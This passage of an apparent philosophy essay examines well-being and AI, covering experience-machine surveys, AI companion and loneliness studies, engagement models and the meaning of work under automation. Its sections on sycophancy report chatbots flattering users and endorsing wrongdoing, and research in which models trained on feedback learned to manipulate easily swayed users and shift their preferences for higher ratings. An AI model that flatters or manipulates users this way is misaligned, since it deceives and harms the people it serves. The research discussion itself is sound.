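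De Brigard's students also had a status quo, the machine. Weijers tried to remove the status quo in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). He described a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live in one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him, whereas only 16 per cent of another 79 were willing to plug into Nozick's original machine.

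Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris has a much better time in the machine, so someone can think that reality is good for people and still think that a great deal of pleasure is worth more. Rowland therefore changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and put it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more fun.

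Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which weakens this apparently strong evidence against hedonism. And when choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even a convinced hedonist should choose it, in case she is wrong. Weijers and others call this the freebie problem. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their answers. Most wrote that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference which life Boris chose. That is fairly good evidence that most people are not hedonists, but not that they would give up much pleasure for reality.

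Attachment to other people may explain more of the results than attachment to reality in general. In unpublished surveys that Weijers presented at a workshop in 2018, 42 per cent of 140 people accepted a permanent place in a machine. In a version where all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent of another 101 people accepted, although they would meet only simulations of them. In another experiment, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves them in the real world, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent.

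### What a survey of intuitions can show

These surveys cannot show whether reality is good for people. Even if 90 per cent of people preferred reality, they could all be mistaken, as most people once were about slavery. But the argument against hedonism depends on what people say about the machine and why they say it, and surveys can test both. The experiments most weaken the fourth and fifth premises. The majority that prefers reality shrinks or disappears when researchers change details that should make no difference, and some people prefer reality for the wrong reasons.

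Weakening an argument against hedonism does not show that hedonism is true. Weijers concludes that his fairest version of the case neither strongly supports nor strongly refutes theories on which only mental states matter. Philosophers also cannot dismiss the surveys by claiming that experts have better judgement, since Löhr found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people. However, the samples are narrow, with many students and online volunteers from English-speaking countries. One exception is Inglis's study at a university in China, where only 5.3 per cent said that a future with every conscious creature plugged into a machine for pure pleasure would be a good one to aim for.

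Together, the results suggest that most people think reality has some value, but that many would give it up for enough happiness. This is still a problem for hedonists, who have to say that reality has no value in itself, and also for anyone who thinks Nozick showed that no amount of pleasure could make up for losing it.

### How an AI companion differs from the machine

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and many people use general chatbots in the same way. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

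Nozick's machine takes away true beliefs, real actions and real people all at once, but technology can take them away separately. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) mentions Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. The houses in Second Life are not real, but a real person controls each neighbour. By contrast, someone using an AI companion may sit in her own kitchen and write about a real argument with her sister, but no other person takes part in the conversation.

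The user of an AI companion usually knows that she is talking to a program. She can also close the app and go to work, whereas people in Nozick's machine stay there without knowing they are in it. The objection that the machine deceives people is therefore weak against companions. In Shelly Kagan's example, a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were all pretending for their own gain. Most people think that his life went worse than he believed. The user of a companion is more like a businessman who has found out that everyone is pretending and still enjoys the compliments.

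### The case that mutual concern is missing

Critics say she lacks someone who cares about her. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, friends want each other to do well, and both know it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) collects several arguments of this kind. Friends confide in each other, but a chatbot has no fears or memories of its own to confide. Friends build up a shared history. They also give things up for each other, as when someone who hates driving collects a friend from the airport, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by being available at three in the morning.

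The argument from shared history is the weakest because it depends on the limits of current technology. Ruan and colleagues describe a woman who said she was in love with ChatGPT and grieved about once a week, when the system ran out of memory and forgot her. Developers are already giving chatbots longer memories. But her grief also shows how one-sided the relationship was, because only she had lost something. Longer memories would not make the relationship more mutual. A future AI system with its own interests might, but people would then have to ask whether a system built to please its user was free to do otherwise.

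Defenders of AI companions reply that comfort is real wherever it comes from. If a man lies awake after his wife's death and talking to a chatbot calms him enough to sleep, he really is calmer. He may also have nobody else to talk to at that hour, or at all, in which case it is unfair to compare the chatbot with a devoted friend. An objective list theorist can accept all this. She thinks friendship is good for him, but she usually thinks pleasure and relief from pain are good for him too, and the chatbot does not deprive him of a friendship if he could not have had one.

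This reply is strong for someone who is housebound or dying, but weaker for a shy, friendless nineteen-year-old whose loneliness might otherwise have led him to go out and make friends by next year. We would need to follow users over time to learn whether AI companions help people through a lonely period or prolong it.

### The first days and weeks

AI companions seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this with experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), since earlier research had mostly interviewed people who had already chosen to use the apps. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI system built for practical tasks. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger.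 But the longest experiment lasted only a week, and matching a stranger doesn't show that a companion can replace the relationships most lonely people are missing.

A stranger may also do more good as he becomes more familiar. The same review describes a study in which people texted every day with either a chatbot or a randomly chosen peer, and those with a human peer ended up less lonely. The human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have helped, though being able to meet is itself an advantage that people have over chatbots.

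Two longer trials found little effect on the average person. In one, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no detectable effect on their social lives overall. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships.

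In a four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Voice seemed slightly better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. As Ruan and colleagues point out, the trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better than not using one.

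### Whether flattery spoils human company

An AI companion might also change how its user feels about other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, has this effect. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that offered several points of view and took no side.

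In one experiment, 592 people each discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood, and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough. The difference in expected effort was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort about 55 per cent of the time.

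For the longer experiment, the researchers recruited a sample of 1,364 people that matched the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. Those assigned to an AI system had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about situations where they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship. At the end, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the AI system as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to account for part of their lower satisfaction.

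The paper's title combines two separate results. People expected the extra effort after one conversation, while the lower satisfaction appeared over three weeks. Nobody measured how much effort their later conversations with friends took. Because both groups used AI, the comparison shows the added effect of flattery, not the effect of using AI. Why people prefer a flattering system anyway is a question about choice. Still, the effect did not depend on people having few friends or trusting AI unusually much, so it may not be limited to a few vulnerable people.

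### A year later, and the heaviest users

Zhang and colleagues followed users of Character.AI for much longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were still doing so at the end, and had also come to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Among the 331 who had not stopped using chatbots, 173 described them as company of some kind in the first survey and 217 did in the second. So some people start out curious and end up with an AI companion without having decided to have one.

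Those who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The association is weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time in company, which was associated with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers asked about time in company only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. People who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to chatbots to fill the time. Also, 63 per cent of the original group did not return, many because they had left the website that recruited them.

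The best experiments therefore involve people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, whereas the worrying results come from much heavier users. No researcher has assigned people to spend hours a day with a companion for a year, and an ethics committee might well refuse permission. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonelier people may use companions more, or both. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which isolated people find companions especially useful, but dependent use is also most likely to worsen loneliness among people who lack human support. This pattern complicates the defence of companions as a help to people with no alternative.

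### What would change each theorist's mind

A hedonist should care a great deal about these results, because the relief that De Freitas and colleagues studied is a benefit and would be a large one if it lasted. If better studies showed that years of heavy use left people unhappier, she would oppose such use for that reason alone. She should not care whether users see less of their friends unless they feel worse as a result. For a desire theorist, the benefit depends on what the user wanted. A woman who wanted distraction on a bad night has got it, but one who wanted somebody to love her has not, however she feels.

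An objective list theorist can be glad that a lonely man feels better, but she would not take any measurement of his mood as evidence that he has gained a friend. She is more interested in how he spends his time, so for her the best news in the research by Ibrahim and colleagues is that people who used the flattering system saw as much of others as everyone else did. If a later study found that AI companions had replaced half of people's friendships and left them perfectly cheerful, she would think the users had been seriously harmed, while a hedonist would see no harm to them.

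They could agree about the harm to other people. Suppose a man used to call his brother on Sunday nights and now talks to a companion chatbot instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that the brother also loses the conversation, and he has nothing in its place. If he misses the calls, even a hedonist has to count that as a harm. The trials surveyed only chatbot users, so they would not have recorded this harm.

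## Whether getting what one chooses makes one better off

The man in the last example was free to keep ringing his brother, but he chose to talk to the chatbot instead. If he knows what he is doing, a critic who thinks the choice is bad for him has to explain why her judgement should count for more than his. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method known as *revealed preference*. Technology companies rely on it when they take a customer's return as a sign that they have done that customer good.

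### The case for trusting choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), J. S. Mill argued that people understand their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider. A neighbour who sees a woman playing an online game for three hours every night may not know that she plays it with her sister in Canada. The woman also lives with the results, so she has a reason to notice if the game is making her miserable.

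People who override others' choices have less reason to notice when they are wrong, and they may have interests of their own. In the 1960s, some British doctors gave gay men electric shocks, believing this would help them. An AI company that decided what was good for its users could make a similar error affecting hundreds of millions of people at once, and some of its errors would probably benefit it financially.

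This is a strong argument for letting people choose, but it doesn't show that they always gain from what they choose. Mill's point about knowledge is also weaker for some products. A company that has tested thousands of notifications may know better than the woman does what will bring her back to its game at midnight.

### What a click reveals

Suppose Tom is watching videos in bed at eleven. His *actual* desire is to see another one. If he realised he would still be awake at two, he would rather sleep, so his *informed* desire is to sleep. He also wishes the videos didn't tempt him. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires *second-order*, and used the example of an addict who wants a drug but wants not to want it. Information alone may not help the addict, who can know everything about the drug and still crave it.

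Tom's click shows only that the next video attracted him more than anything else on the screen. A purchase usually takes more thought, but what he buys depends on what he can afford and what the seller has told him. If he rates a chatbot's advice, he is at least judging it, though usually before he has tried it.

People come closer to revealing second-order desires when they restrict themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them a tool for limiting their own future use of apps. Setting a limit was optional, but those with the tool cut their use by about 16 per cent. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, which is a large share but implies that most use has other causes.

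### A model of a divided user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media user to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, although the guest may want somebody to take it away.

In their model, a platform shows a user one item after another. Her reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until she has had enough. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. For each item, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Her impulsive self ignores *W*. With probability *p*, an item captures its attention, and she moves on to the next without deciding to.

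A visit therefore has two phases. At first she views 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then she has had enough, but she views another *p*/(1 − *p*) items before she gets a chance to leave, and loses *W* on each of them:

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 3 and *q* is 0.8. The platform can change only how gripping its content is:

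| Chance that an item grips her (*p*) | Average items per visit | Average benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that maximises time spent will choose the last row, where she stays three times as long as she would like and gains nothing. If it goes any further, she foresees a loss and stops visiting. Its managers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

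This user is unusually wise, because she predicts her impulses correctly and stays away whenever a visit isn't worth it. The platform can take away her benefit, but on average it can't leave her worse off than if it did not exist. Someone who underestimates her impulses can end up worse off on average. If *p* is 0.95 and she visits expecting to leave after five items, she will on average view 24 and lose 9.

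Gripping content can be good for her, up to a point. Suppose more gripping items are also more valuable, so that *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. Her benefit is then greatest when *p* is about 0.55 and she views about six items. A platform that maximises her viewing time would push *p* to about 0.94, and she would view nearly twenty items for no benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users but can observe only how long they stay. Longer visits may mean that the content has become better or just harder to leave. Managers with better intentions would not solve this problem unless they also measured something else.

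### Paying people to leave

Allcott and colleagues tested whether people benefit from a platform they choose to use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off it for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then took 1,661 users who would accept $102 and paid a random group that amount to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections.

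Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the others, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

The improvement was small, and a much larger experiment around the 2020 election found even smaller ones, about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Still, participants felt slightly better on average without Facebook, though one would expect someone who needs $100 to give it up to feel worse. A defender of choice can fairly reply that they wanted news and contact with distant cousins as well as good feelings, but this doesn't explain why they valued Facebook less once they had lived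 without it. A better reason for caution is that the first experiment excluded everyone who would have refused $102, and they may have had the most to lose.

Other people's choices can also make a product hard to refuse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this by making more than 1,000 American college students offers that could lead to real payments. In an earlier version of the paper, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to leave Instagram, while everyone else stayed. Yet the average user would pay $28 to have all participating students at the university, herself included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have them all leave Instagram.

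For these students, being the only one without TikTok is worse than having it, but many of them think it would be better still if nobody had it. Using the app is therefore not a sign that they are confused or weak-willed. Download figures reflect only the first preference, because no student can choose for everyone to go without it. Parents who buy an AI tutor only because their daughter's classmates have one may be in the same position. However, the amounts are for four weeks among students, and a student who would enjoy a month without TikTok might not want to abolish it.

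Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what users engage with and what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), 806 Twitter users rated tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Of the political tweets chosen by the ranking, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent attacked the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the latest political tweets. Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but not its political tweets.

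When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But there were signs that users would see less from people they disagreed with. Asking people what they want may get closer to their reflective desires, but they can reflect and still prefer to hear from their own side.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbot developers often train their systems on people's ratings, which seem more thoughtful than clicks but may still reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised almost anything they told it. The company said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

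In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

They then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single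 reply. In those experiments people also wrote to the other person, and 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". If they wanted an honest outside opinion, they did not get one, so this is a failure even on the simplest desire theory. Their high ratings showed that they *thought* they had got what they wanted.

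The experiment did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so its results may partly show that criticism makes people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier research, compared flattery with neutrality in an extra experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This suggests that the harm from flattery alone may be smaller than the earlier figures imply, although the experiment was not a direct replication because blaming someone differs from refusing to apologise.

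Ibrahim and colleagues found the same preference for flattery when they let 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. Some people seem to have wanted company more than advice, and to have got it, so they weren't all mistaking flattery for good advice.

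### Whether newer models flatter less

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that its models flattered users in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked for guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The company then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users push back against advice. On a difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people in conversations about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic used its own models as graders and says it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training.

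Some of the newest models show little bias for or against the user on one test. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, gave models the same conflict twice, once as the user would describe it and once in a neutral third-person account. A score above 0.5 means a model tends to blame the user less when she tells the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

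Isley and colleagues also found that tactful replies score worse on common measures of flattery. They rewrote people's blunt replies on the Reddit forum to acknowledge the writer's point of view while still saying that the writer was wrong. The rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic, although their verdicts had hardly changed. In an experiment, 200 people rated the tactful versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the writer would be more likely to listen to them. This is encouraging because it suggests a chatbot can be honest without being harsh. But both versions gave the same verdict, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose tactful criticism over being told they were right.

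The chatbots that ordinary people use may also flatter more than research suggests. Most researchers test models through developers' programming interfaces. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same questions through these interfaces and through the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with one large exception. When the researchers gave DeepSeek each side of a quarrel separately, it told both people they were in the right in 82.3 per cent of cases through the developers' interface, but in only 43 per cent through the consumer version.

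### Systems that change what people want

So far the user's desires have stayed the same, even if her clicks reveal them badly. But an AI system can change her desires, and it may earn a better score by doing so. Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A "reward function" here is a rule for scoring outcomes by what a person wants.

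Suppose Mia likes local news and rates it 6 out of 10 every day. A system that recommends it earns 600 points over 100 days. Another system spends the first 20 days drawing her into conspiracy videos, which she rates 4. She then comes to love them and rates them 9 for the remaining 80 days, so this system earns 80 + 720 = 800 points. All her ratings are sincere. The second system doesn't need to intend to change her tastes, because training favours whatever scores well.

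Judging the system by what Mia wanted at the start would stop it from steering her toward conspiracy videos, because she would have rated them very low. But the same rule would give a music teacher no credit for a pupil who arrives hating opera and leaves loving it. Carroll and colleagues consider eight ways of scoring a system when preferences change, including by a person's first preferences, her last ones, and those she would have developed without the system. Each either permits influence that seems plainly bad or is so cautious that it rules out influence people would welcome.

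Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. Simulated users are not people, but the result shows why good average ratings may hide harm to a few users.

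*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects aligning AI with preferences. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is more like a conclusion than a starting point. People may also have no settled ranking of goods as different as a career and a friendship, which leaves a system with no definite preference to satisfy. They propose holding each system to standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should negotiate. This explains what Mia's first preferences could not, since changing a pupil's taste is part of a music teacher's job, but making people love conspiracies is not part of a news service's job. Somebody still has to decide what a general assistant's job is, which raises the problem of paternalism in AI design.

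### Whether better desires solve the problem

A desire theorist can accept nearly all of this evidence because she doesn't claim that clicks are desires. She can say that well-being depends on the desires people would endorse if they were informed and had time to reflect.

Her reply works very well for the collective trap. The students' strongest desire is for everyone to leave TikTok, and it goes unfulfilled however freely each of them uses the app. Her reply also works for the divided user. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire each morning for another dose, which the addict can always get. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires implies that taking up the drug is good for you. Giving priority to desires about one's whole life avoids this, because hardly anyone wants to live as an addict.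 Similarly, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users could authorise AI systems to help them act on their higher-order goals.

Reflection can also be mistaken. A man whose parents taught him that leisure is sinful may regret every film he watches and wish he didn't want to watch them. His life probably wouldn't go better if a machine helped him stop. Kleinberg and colleagues treat people's reflective preferences as the ones that count, which seems right for someone who regrets eating crisps but less so for this man.

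Better information might help him, but a warning may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some of them saw a banner throughout saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and were slightly less keen to use it again, as an informed-desire theorist would expect, but they didn't become reliably less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. This suggests that people can know about an influence without escaping it, although the experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and a banner gives people much less than full information.

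Even a fully informed choice may not make a person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since childhood and chooses to stay in the monastery because he can't imagine life outside it. Information would help him, but John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some desire theorists accept that this would be the best life for her, while many other people take the example as proof that desire theory is false.

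The hardest case for the desire theorist is Mia, because the system may have changed her second-order desires too. She may now be proud of seeing through official lies and glad to be that sort of person. If we show her the facts, she will interpret them in the light of her new beliefs. The theorist can answer that desires don't count if manipulation produced them, but must then define manipulation. Defining it as influence that leaves people with worse desires relies on a standard other than desire. A better definition is influence that people would reject if they understood how it worked. Mia might well be angry to learn that a system drew her in because doing so would raise her ratings, while the pupil who came to love opera would probably thank his teacher.

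That test depends on some part of Mia that the system has not shaped. It is harder to apply to a child who has talked to an AI companion since she was three. She may grow up approving of everything it did to her, and she has no earlier desires to compare with the ones it gave her.

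## Whether a good life needs effort and being needed

Many people, on reflection, want to be useful to somebody. An AI system that satisfied all their other desires could make that one much harder to satisfy. The economist John Maynard Keynes saw a version of this problem early in the Great Depression.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. People would then face the "permanent problem" of how to live well without having to struggle for a living. He expected them to find this hard. He thought evolution had fitted people for the struggle, and that most of the rich, who had already escaped it, were using their freedom badly. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week, since he thought three hours a day would be enough to keep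 most people content.

Developed countries are roughly as rich as Keynes expected, but most people with jobs still work about 40 hours a week, not the fifteen he predicted, according to a commentary published by Project Syndicate (2014). He knew that some people want to be richer than their neighbours, and that growth can never satisfy that desire, but he may have underestimated how strong it is. People may also work long hours because they like their work or because nobody offers a fifteen-hour job. Long hours are therefore weak evidence that people need work to live well.

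### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a *post-instrumental* world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant.

In *shallow redundancy*, machines take over paid jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by building a culture of leisure that educates them for hobbies, conversation, sport and the arts. A teacher who loses her job still has reasons to go running and study Spanish, because nobody else can get fit or learn Spanish for her.

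In *deep redundancy*, she loses those reasons too. Tiny machines condition her body while she sleeps, and an AI system edits her brain so that she wakes up speaking Spanish. She can still run and study if she likes, but she no longer has to do either to get fit or learn Spanish.

Bostrom considers several things that might still be valuable in such a world. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander presents them as answers to people who make stricter and stricter demands on a good life:

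- Pleasure. Technology could safely make people feel better than anyone has ever felt.
- Appreciation. People could enjoy art, or scientific truths that AI had already discovered. Someone might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades, but Bostrom thinks a cup of tea on her 200th birthday could be as good as one a century earlier.
- Activities that people do for their own sake, such as climbing a mountain. Climbers already know that a helicopter could take them to the top.
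- Artificial purpose. AI could design challenges for people, or people could give each other reasons to act. For example, one person might arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest.
- Ties to other people and traditions. A machine cannot fast on Yom Kippur for a believer. If a woman hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do it.

A hedonist needs only the first item. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will want more, and the last item looks the most promising because it doesn't depend on people doing anything better than machines. Alexander has doubts even about that item, because he thinks going to church might feel like filing a tax return if a superintelligent AI worked out which religion was true and exactly what each act of worship achieved.

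Bostrom also argues that the pleasures of such a life might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that to show this, Bostrom would have to explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, and he doesn't.

### What an achievement requires

People who fear that AI will take meaning out of life often have achievement in mind. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford analyses it as a difficult process that competently causes a result. The process must be difficult for the person doing it, and she must understand what she is doing well enough that her success is not an accident. A thief who works out the combination of a safe over several nights has achieved something, though not something admirable, while one who guesses it on his first try has just been lucky. Bradford does not require the result to be valuable in itself, which is why reaching the top of a mountain can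 count.

Susan Wolf sets more demanding conditions for a meaningful life. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life is meaningful when someone loves things worth loving and does something worthwhile with or for them. She discusses Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. If they drugged him so that he loved rolling it, he would be fulfilled, but she doesn't think his life would be meaningful. A doctor who saves lives but is bored by the work doesn't meet her conditions either, because the doctor does something worthwhile without loving it.

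These ideas can be combined into an argument that AI threatens meaning:

1. A meaningful life involves active engagement with worthwhile things, and achievement is one of its main forms.
2. A person achieves a worthwhile result only if her own difficult and competent effort brings it about.
3. AI systems will become able to produce nearly every worthwhile result better than people can.
4. If they do, people's efforts will no longer produce those results, or the results will no longer depend on people's efforts.
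5. So people will lose one of the main sources of meaning.

The fourth premise treats the loss of effort and the loss of being needed as one loss. Suppose a mathematician spends two years proving a theorem that an AI system could have proved in a minute. If she never asks the system, her own effort produces the proof, and by Bradford's definition she has achieved as much as she would have a century ago. But turning down help doesn't make her needed, because mathematicians could have got the proof from the system if she had given up.

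At work, people often can't turn down help, because an employer decides how they do the job. John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for what workers may lose. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort and time it took, and how freely the person did it. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software may work as hard as ever, but she does none of the planning. Even the programmers who built AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, did not find its winning moves. An engineer who designs a car for robots to build keeps the creative part of the work, but few jobs are like his.

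This shows that particular achievements can disappear, but not that people will have fewer overall. A mechanic who keeps a hundred welding robots running may solve harder problems than the welders did. A biologist who no longer spends years working out the shape of one protein can take on a question that was out of her reach. Whether people achieve less depends on which tasks employers leave to them, and Danaher and Nyholm have good reason to worry that most workers won't get the interesting ones.

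Nyholm and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that someone who publishes an essay written mostly by AI deserves little credit if it is good, but plenty of blame if it is full of falsehoods that she didn't check. A worker who supervises AI could therefore lose most of the credit for success while remaining responsible for failure.

### The reply from games

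People already do many difficult things that nobody needs them to do. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could drop her ball into the hole by hand, but she accepts rules that forbid this because they make golf possible. A machine that gets balls into holes more efficiently is therefore no more of a threat to golf than her ability to put the ball there herself. Suits thought that in a utopia where people had everything they needed, playing games would be the only thing left worth doing.

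Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist who values achievement, explains in *Games and the Good* (2006) why this might be a good way to live. A difficult goal usually requires a person to fit many steps together, as a chess player does when she gives up a pawn now to open a line of attack ten moves later. Hurka thinks this kind of achievement is valuable even when the goal is trivial, just as understanding something complicated is good even if the knowledge is useless. A scientist who cures a disease does better still, because what she achieves is good as well as difficult.

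Danaher develops the idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He expects machines to become better than people at most useful tasks, and argues that a life of games, in a broad sense that includes crafts and imaginary worlds, could still be very good. Players develop skills, make friends and learn to lose gracefully, and they can always invent another game. Such a life is also real, unlike the illusion in Nozick's experience machine, because someone who wins at chess has actually beaten another person.

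Alexander isn't sure that sport would survive in Bostrom's utopia. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and the results of competitions would rarely be surprising. If people had artificial bodies, the winner might be whoever could afford the best one. This is a bigger problem for some games than others. Chess players could agree to compete with ordinary brains, much as cyclists agree not to use motors, although somebody would have to enforce the rule.

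Suits himself had a more serious doubt. His Grasshopper, who defends the life of play, fears that most people would not find life worth living if they couldn't believe they were doing something useful. In a reply published alongside Hurka's paper, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argued instead that games are valuable mainly because play is good, and only secondarily as achievements. In a more recent essay, *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, he argues that games could not fully make up for the loss of good work.

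### Whether anyone would need you

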